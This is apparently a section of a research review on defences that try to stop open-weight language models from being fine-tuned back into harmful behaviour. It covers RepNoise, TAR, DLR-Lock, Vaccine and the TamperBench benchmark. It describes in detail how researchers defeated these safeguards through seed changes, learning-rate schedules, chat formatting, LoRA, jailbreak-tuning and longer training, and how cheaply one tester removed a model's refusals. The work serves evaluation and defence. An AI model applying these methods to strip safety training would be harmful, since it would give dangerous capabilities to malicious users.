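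The cause is probably how little pre-training the models received. Each run had 20,000 updates on 32 passages of 256 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens, a tiny fraction of SmolLM3's pre-training. A full-scale run might produce a stronger or weaker block, and freezing 30% of the weights might hurt performance more when the network has much more to learn. The experiments also didn't include a randomly initialized network for comparison, so it is unclear whether an attacker would do better to train from scratch.

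### Who holds the mask

Authorized users did at least as well as unauthorized ones on every task, with the largest advantages on grammar, duplicate questions, sentence similarity and entailment. But *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* says the mask only partly makes up for the damage, so the protection also reduces performance for authorized users.

All authorized users share the same secret mask. TinyLlama's mask would take up less than 140 megabytes at one bit per weight, and a single leak would make it available to everyone. Gated access has the same weakness, but with a larger file. The developer cannot change the mask without repeating the pre-training.

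An attacker might also work out parts of the mask from the weights. The paper considers an attacker who sees the gradients but doesn't know the mask, the share of weights it covers, or how masking affects the gradients. The gradient sizes of trained and frozen weights overlap too much for such an attacker to separate them reliably from a few observations. But real attackers could read the paper and train small masked models to learn what to expect. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* suggests that weight sizes or second derivatives might reveal the mask, though it does not test this.

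### Making every training step cost more

That paper's own method, DLR-Lock, is built to work even when the attacker knows exactly what the defender did. During inference, a network can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but training has to keep or recompute them to calculate the gradients. DLR-Lock exploits this difference by replacing a large block in each transformer layer with a chain of about 140 to 150 thin layers. The chain has roughly as many weights as the block and is trained to reproduce its outputs. Freezing the new layers or using LoRA does not avoid storing or recomputing the extra results, because the gradients still have to pass back through the chain.

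*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights, on Wikipedia text. The locked model never matched the original's lowest loss, and reaching its own lowest loss took at least 6.4 times as much computation as the original needed to reach the same level. At the highest learning rate, the locked model diverged.

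Locking lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 40.3% to 36.8% and on easy science questions from 55.9% to 50.7%. It can also slow the model for people who never fine-tune it. With specially written software and the longest chains, a version with 8 billion weights took 1.22 times as long to process 32,768-token inputs and 2.35 times as long to process 1,024-token inputs.

The locking makes fine-tuning six times as expensive for legitimate users and attackers alike, but the model is small enough that both could afford it. An attacker can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the chains, which costs about as much as the locking did. That is expensive for a single fine-tuning job, but one group could do this once and publish the unlocked model for everyone else.

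## How blocking holds up against stronger attackers

Most of the results so far come from tests in which a defence's developers also chose the attacks. Other researchers have since attacked many of the same models, and some defenders have repeated their own tests more thoroughly. Most of these attackers used ordinary fine-tuning and changed the random seed, learning rate, training data or number of steps.

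### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise and TAR on the models their developers had published. They first repeated the original attacks with the original code.

The RepNoise code presented the attacker's examples in the same order every time and always picked the model's most likely next word, so repeating an attack would give the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at the two highest of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same attack.

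TAR did no better. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks on the biosecurity model failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama 3.

A defender who runs each attack once can easily miss one that succeeds only some of the time. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single test has a 70% chance of missing it. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once.

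Nguyen and colleagues also found that RepNoise's results varied with the random seed when they compared it with their own method, BECON. After 20 passes over harmful training data, 15.7% of the RepNoise model's answers were unsafe, compared with 27.5% for BECON, so RepNoise seemed to be the better defence. With two more seeds, RepNoise's rate rose to 44.4% and 36.9%, while BECON's was 24.6% both times. At a higher learning rate, RepNoise's rates for the three seeds were 9.6%, 46.2% and 42.2%.

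### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues next replaced each team's training code with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the data and settings the same. The attacks became more reliable, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the unprotected one. The standard trainer differed from the teams' code only in details, such as which parts of each example counted towards the loss.

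The learning-rate schedule also mattered. In some of the original attacks on TAR, the gradients were so large in the first few steps that the loss shot up, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates damaged the model. When they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's apparent resistance may therefore have depended partly on instability early in training, which an attacker can avoid with a routine change to the schedule.

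Changing the question format exposed some of the knowledge that TAR's first release was meant to lack. The standard test gives the model a bare multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and had either people or GPT-4o read the model's written answers. Accuracy was then above 45%, without any further training. The second release no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

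The attacker's data did not have to be harmful. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on text containing knowledge its defenders wanted it to keep brought back much of its accuracy on hazardous biology. The hazardous knowledge must still have been in the model, as in the Wikipedia experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. Qi and colleagues therefore warn against describing such methods as removing or unlearning information.

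They also object to averaging results over attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the version of the TAR paper they examined, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard, accounted for only two.

Tamirisa and colleagues now average each attack over three seeds. They have also narrowed their claim about TAR. Qi and colleagues describe the claim as resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance for hundreds of steps in their 2025 abstract.

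### Trying more learning rates

In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defences at five learning rates. They fine-tuned each model on WMDP biosecurity questions until its accuracy passed 60%, for at most 510 steps. The defences are all unlearning methods applied to Llama 3.1 8B, except for the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs at four of the rates, or the final accuracy where the average model did not reach 60% within 510 steps.

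| Defence | Accuracy before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300* | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | only 55.8% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | only 46.8% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | only 49.9% | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | only 50.6% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
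| NPO, sharpness-aware | 27.5% | only 45.6% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | only 44.4% | 223* | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | only 30.7% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pre-training data | 40.8% | not tested | not tested | only 47.6% | 126 |

*The spread of the results implies that one of the three runs never reached 60%.

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine defences applied after pre-training held for all 510 steps, so a defender who tested only that rate would conclude that most of them worked. At the two highest rates, none of the nine lasted more than 70 steps on average. With TAR, the attack still took three to seven times as long as on the unprotected model. But TAR failed after about as many steps as its defenders had simulated. In their own tests, it had held reliably for about eight times as long.

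The filtered model resisted longest at both of the rates used on it. Rosati and colleagues did not attack it at lower rates because even an unfiltered version of that model learns little at those rates. Still, 126 steps is far short of the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported for the same kind of model. The training data probably explains much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained their attacked models on hazardous text, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained theirs on questions like those in the test. A model can answer many of these questions without knowing the subject, so some of the gain may have come from learning how the questions are written. This would affect every row of the table, so 60% accuracy does not prove that a model has regained the dangerous knowledge.

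Rosati and colleagues also found that optimizers that take curvature into account undid the earlier defences very easily.

### A stronger attack on IMMA

Rosati and colleagues re-tested whether IMMA stops a model from relearning nudity, using a LoRA attack that was evidently stronger than Zheng and Yeh's. The original Stable Diffusion produced 346 detections of nudity on the test prompts, and the version with nudity erased produced 59. After the attack, the erased model without IMMA produced 311, only 10% fewer than the original, compared with 60% fewer in Zheng and Yeh's test.

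With IMMA, the attacked model produced about 128 detections, 63% fewer than the original Stable Diffusion, compared with 80% fewer in Zheng and Yeh's test. IMMA prevented about three fifths of the detections that the attack would otherwise have produced, at least as large a share as before, but the number remaining was still more than twice what it was before the attack. IMMA seems to prevent a fairly stable share of detections, but how many get through depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

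### Training for longer

An attacker can also train for longer without changing any settings. SOPHON's block failed after 2,500 steps of Adam. To find out how often this happens with language models, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B.

They fine-tuned each protected and unprotected model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They ran this attack at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on protected models and 12 on unprotected ones. Each run had 21 checkpoints, closer together near the start. At every checkpoint, they measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a scoring model that rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request.

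In all 72 runs, the protected model ended more harmful than it was at release. The average increase was 0.372, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. An increase as small as 0.022 hardly shows that a defence failed, so the comparison with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to final harmfulness. The six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528.

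They often caused little delay either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training text as in the unprotected model.

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. But this model was less capable from the start. Its accuracy on the ability questions was 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the unprotected Zephyr, and fell to 37.8% by the end of the strongest attack. On Qwen3, VAA did not prevent harmful answers, but the attack damaged the model. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy on the ability questions dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing.

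Fine-tuning a Vaccine-defended Llama 2 on harmful answers raised both its harmfulness, from 0.013 to 0.393, and its ability, from 45.1% to 53.7%. Vaccine had probably reduced the model's ability somewhat, and the fine-tuning incidentally restored it.

Zloczower and colleagues used only one seed per run, and Qi and colleagues' results show how much the choice of seed can affect the outcome. Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain 72 increases out of 72, but it could explain a single result, such as VAA's on Zephyr. All the harmful examples came from one dataset. Each attack also stopped after a limited amount of training, so VAA might still fail if someone trained for longer.

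### Fifteen defences, four kinds of loss

Zloczower and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. They sorted fifteen defences by their intended effect on the attacker. Twelve are anchoring defences, which are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, are self-destruction defences.

They also sorted the defences by the loss the defender minimizes. In the table, L_align is the ordinary loss that keeps the released model safe and useful, and L_harm is the loss on harmful answers.

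| Kind of loss | Formula | Where the protection stops | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ × L_capability(θ) | At the largest change δ considered | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Removal | L_align − β × L_harm + α × R_purge | At the internal features present during defence training | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | L_align + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | At the end of the simulation | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
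| Coupling | L_align + L_couple | At the weights where the defender set up the link | SEAM, SDD |

R_purge rewards removing useful structure from the model's activations on harmful text. R rewards the outcome the defender wants after the simulated attack. For TAR this is a model that still lacks the capability or still refuses, and for CTRAP it is a model that has stopped working, so the same formula can serve either strategy. L_couple ties improvement on harmful data to damage elsewhere.

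Four of these defences are new to this report. T-Vaccine applies Vaccine's disturbances only to selected layers, and Antibody resembles Booster. AntiDote trains against LoRA matrices that a second network generates, and KT-IPA combines removal with adversarial training. The groups overlap. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under robust regions but also discuss it as a look-ahead defence.

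### Does a finite attacker explain the failures?

Zloczower and colleagues extend their criticism of look-ahead defences to all four groups. They argue that in each group the defender prepares for a limited attacker, and that enough training moves the model beyond what the defender prepared for.

This is hard to dispute as a description, since any defence a developer can compute must have a limit. Some direct evidence also supports it as an explanation. TAR held out longer when its simulated attacks were longer, and it withstood two-phase attacks only after the simulation included one.

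But the diagnosis doesn't predict how long a defence will last. SOPHON's block lasted about 50 times as long as its simulation. VAA used the same kind of loss on Zephyr and Qwen3 with very different results. Filtering the pre-training data involves no model of the attacker, though a filtered model can still learn the missing subject with enough training. How long a defence lasts seems to depend more on whether the model still holds the restricted knowledge than on how much of the attack the defender simulated.

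The continued-training experiment also did not test the proposed mechanism. Zloczower and colleagues did not measure how far the weights had moved when harmfulness began to rise, or vary the size of the protected region. A better test would be to double that region's size for one defence and check whether harmfulness began to rise later. They did not test a removal defence, although the repeated attacks on RepNoise suggest that such defences do no better.

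Whatever the mechanism, testers should try long attacks, because most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from earlier work on adversarial attacks, by Carlini and others, that testers should keep increasing the number of attack steps until doubling it no longer helps.

### TamperBench: many attacks on many models

Each of these studies varied one or two things about the attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test that varies many at once. They attacked 21 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion weights, including five published versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences.

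The benchmark has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to simulate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Three fine-tune it on harmful data, one using LoRA, one updating every weight, and one using data in several languages. Another three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which pairs harmful training examples with the kinds of prompts people use to get around refusals. The last disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

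For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 different settings, making 7,560 attempts in total. Hossain and colleagues kept the attempt with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search can select an attack that badly damages the model. When they removed it, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack.

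All 21 models failed, each with a highest score within the limit above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of them, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, at 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker doesn't need a specialized method.

The models hardly differ enough to rank. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the highest scores all lay between 0.86 and 0.90. Safety and instruction training seemed to make Qwen3 models slightly harder to corrupt than their base versions, but Llama 3 models slightly easier. The base and trained Llama models refused about equally often after an attack, but the trained ones wrote better answers, which may explain their higher scores. In smaller tests on larger models, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA training,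 both higher than their 8-billion-weight counterparts.

TAR was the only one of the five defended versions of Llama 3 that clearly lowered the worst score, from 0.88 to 0.76. Before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using each paper's recommended settings. Booster, SDD and two others left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the average slightly on one model, from 0.85 to 0.79.

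TamperBench tested only defences that aim to keep a model refusing harmful requests, so its scores don't apply to models that lack the relevant knowledge. A high score shows that the model's answers are specific and convincing, but not necessarily correct. The test also focuses mainly on attackers who fine-tune, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attackers can get some safeguarded models to comply without fine-tuning.

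### What an attack costs

Defenders can reply that delaying an attacker is useful even if the defense eventually fails, but how useful depends on how much compute the extra steps take. Casper and colleagues report that defenders often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* give a rough idea of what several hundred steps cost. About 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion weights took 17 hours on two processors, or 12 seconds of processor time per step. If a processor rents for two to three dollars an hour, the whole attack costs about 70 to 100 dollars, and a defence that lasts 500 steps costs the attacker an extra three to five dollars. The cost per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights the model uses for each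 token, so 500 steps on a model that uses 100 times as many would cost a few hundred dollars.

Figures for a much stronger model are similar. *Automated draft from LLL*, a newsletter, summarizes an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. With about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, one tester reduced the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its main abilities. That attack removed ordinary refusals, not a block designed to resist fine-tuning. But even if a block had made the computing 20 times as expensive, about the least that SOPHON achieved against Adam, it would have cost less than $10,000. That would deter a curious individual but not a criminal group or a company.

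Money is not the only obstacle. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tools and jailbreaks;
- skilled developers, who can run LoRA on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can fine-tune every weight of a large model;
- well-resourced actors, whose skills, data and computing power rival the developer's own.

Even if a defence stops skilled developers and leaves far fewer people able to attack, a single professional team can still share an unprotected copy with everyone else. AI may also be reducing the skill an attack requires. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if attackers have a model that can do the engineering for them, resistance depends largely on how much the attack costs. It calls the present barriers "frighteningly low".

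Delay is therefore most useful when the attacker must repeat the work and nobody is likely to share the result. It could also help for a short time after release, while defenders prepare, but it would have to last for days or weeks. 500 steps at 12 seconds each on one processor take less than two hours.

### Damaged models and weak attackers

A second reply is that some successful attacks leave the attacker with a worse model, as happened with VAA on Qwen3 and, to a lesser extent, with CTRAP on Zephyr. But an attacker can discard a damaged model and start again, as TamperBench's search does. In every case, the search, with 40 attempts per attack, found a harmful model that had kept at least nine tenths of its general knowledge. Some of the defences that held up best had also made the model less capable before release, which affects legitimate users even if nobody attacks.

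The case for these methods is stronger against people who make little effort or mean no harm. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned the settings of two defences against this weak attack. Booster then lowered the attacked Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the score of the base version of Llama 3 only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, none of the tuned defences brought the score below 0.82.

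Accidental damage is common enough that protecting against it is useful. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless data, its average harmfulness score was 0.35. A defence called CRL, which extends circuit breaking, reduced this to 0.26 but did not change the average under malicious attacks. Such defences have some value in what Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime, but very little in what they call the security regime. Their theorem on rescaled weights supports this conclusion for one class of methods.

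Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe safeguards the way manufacturers describe safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover burglars with better tools or more time, and a buyer can decide whether that protection is enough. An equivalent claim for a model would specify the fine-tuning methods, range of learning rates, amount of data and number of steps that its safeguards had withstood, with the worst result over several seeds.

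### What developers test before release

Developers have published very little of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly, but none mentioned training the model to resist fine-tuning. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues also checked several image and video generators often used to make deepfakes, and found no mention of either practice. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.

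Developers can also use harmful fine-tuning to measure how dangerous a model could become once its safeguards are gone, rather than to test a block. Tse and colleagues recommend that the developer fine-tune the model for biological or cyber misuse and compare the result with other available models. This test is useful even if the developer expects the safeguards to fail. Their framework treats such tests as necessary before releasing the weights of a frontier model, and calls for new ones whenever the training data, training methods, architecture or tools change significantly. It also advises developers to allow for more uncertainty about the remaining risk than they would with a closed model.
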